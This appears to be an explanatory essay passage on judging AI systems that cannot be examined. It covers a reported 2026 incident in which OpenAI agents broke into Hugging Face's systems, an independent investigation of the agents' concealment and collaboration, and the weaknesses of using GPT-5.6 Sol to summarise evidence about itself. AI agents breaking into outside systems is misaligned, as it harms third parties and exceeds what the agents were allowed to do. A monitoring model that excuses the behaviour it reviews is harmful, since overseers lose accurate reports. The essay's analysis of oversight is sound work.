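The guessers did better when they got repeated feedback about the numbers. People seldom get such feedback outside a laboratory, since a developer who refuses an audit rarely publishes later what the auditor would have found. The players who stayed silent also had no innocent reason to do so, whereas a real company might have one. The experiment therefore shows that people can be too generous when they interpret silence, but not how suspicious they should be of a company that refuses an audit.

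Shoppers have also failed to see missing information as a warning. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after the law required nutrition labels in the 1990s. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels but most of the high-fat ones didn't, so shoppers could have guessed that a dressing without a label was probably high in fat. Evidently many didn't, because sales of the fattest dressings fell when labels became compulsory.

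### Investigating a model that is switched off

After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and stopped even its own researchers from using it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The model was secret before the incident and switched off afterwards, so the public could never examine it.

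OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked and what they could not find out.

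OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened and in what order, how the models reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, although related events had begun in May and continued after 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. They also did not ask how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the models might do something worse in other circumstances.

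The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts, which are records of what each model did and the reasoning it wrote down, and OpenAI later added about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so nobody could assume they were typical. On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the collection was by taking a random sample of 100 messages from a separate log and looking for the transcript each came from. The results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing, and when OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, it found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of it.

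The investigators listed this gap as a limitation in their draft. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they found the likely author of 99 of the 100 messages. With one failure in 100, up to about 5% of messages could still have come from models outside the collection, and some transcripts were incomplete, but this was a great improvement on 30%. A good test for any collection of records is to take items from one source that ought to appear in another and count how many do.

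Records can also be wrong. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false output for some commands. The investigators found only small, easily recognised false entries, but could not rule out subtler ones.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This model had produced about 5% of the activity under investigation and the prototype had produced the rest, so the investigators were relying on a model to summarise evidence that was partly about its own activity.

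The investigators acknowledge that Sol made mistakes they did not notice for some time. It once overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the model whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

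In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) argues that the investigation was a real test of the idea that people will be able to protect themselves from dangerous AI by using other AI systems, and that the idea "came up short". Goyal and colleagues emphasise how little authority the investigators had. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and California's SB 53 did not require the company to report the incident, because the law covers only a narrow class of critical incidents.

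The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. They checked some of Sol's work by hand, but admit they often had to accept what it reported without verification. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent", since the company provided the models' written reasoning and access to its staff. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way.

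The investigation produced much better evidence than a company's account of itself, and it improved because the investigators kept reporting what was missing. But using Sol was a serious weakness that they could have reduced. Another company's model could have reread a random sample of the transcripts. Someone could also have added invented passages to a copy of the transcripts, counted how many Sol reported, and checked whether it made excuses for them.

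OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt researchers gave the agents. This omission is only mildly suspicious, because the test comes with standard prompts, so OpenAI may not have thought its own worth printing, and the investigators described the instructions in general terms. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because the investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report.

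Someone would have to run the prototype to learn what it would do in a new situation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI had a good reason to switch the prototype off, but encrypting a model does not destroy it, so the company could let investigators run it on computers with no connection to the outside world.

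If it won't, they could test a related model instead. Sol is available and took part in the same incident. But how much this reveals depends on whether the two models behave alike for the same reasons. Suppose a developer's records show that a new version of a model had a certain kind of fault 70% of the time when the previous version had it, and 10% of the time when the previous version didn't. Finding the fault in an old model would then be a good reason to expect it in a new one that nobody outside can test. If the figures were 30% and 25%, testing the old model would hardly help. The same method works for a model that doesn't exist yet, though the records are a poor guide if the developer plans to train it in a completely new way.

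### Relying on the system less

If none of this settles the matter, you can still decide how much to risk. Suppose a good AI system would save you $500 by handling some of your accounts. The earlier rule for when to act on a claim also gives the most you should be willing to lose if the system is bad:

*largest acceptable loss = benefit if the system is good × chance that it is good ÷ chance that it is bad*

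If 40% of good developers would refuse an audit, the odds that a developer who refuses has a good system are 28 to 27, and it makes sense to risk no more than about $520. If the developer agrees to the audit, the odds are 14 to 1, and you could risk $7,000 before the auditor reports. You can use a system without knowing whether it is good, as long as you limit how much money you could lose if it is bad.

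A limit on a system you can't examine must hold even if the system is as bad as you fear. A bank card with only $500 on it meets that test, but an instruction not to spend more than $500 doesn't, because the system has to obey it. You can also let the system draft payments that a person has to approve, though this helps only if the person reads them. Better still, you can give it work you can check. A system you wouldn't trust to choose your investments may still be useful for finding an arithmetic mistake in your accounts, because you can add up the figures yourself.

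Sometimes you can avoid choosing which source to trust. The same week that officials warned about today's encryption, Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack on the methods meant to replace it. Martin reports that Whitehouse considered this attack much less serious, but it might make a cautious person hesitate to switch. Many services solve this by using an old and a new method together, so an attacker has to break both. If the old method has a 10% chance of failing and the new one a 5% chance, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.5%. Independence is plausible here because, as Anthropic explains, the new standards depend on different mathematics. Combining the methods can't protect messages that someone has already recorded if they were encrypted with only the old one.

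Waiting can also limit the risk, especially when the system is new. If a developer won't let anyone examine a model before its release, you can let other people use it first and see what they find. Someone still has to use it first, though, and waiting doesn't help if the model might cause a disaster rather than just write poor summaries.

All of these precautions assume that you decide whether to rely on the system. Hugging Face never chose to use OpenAI's prototype and could not have known it existed. The people who could have limited the damage worked at OpenAI, and they did not realise what their agents had done until a week later.
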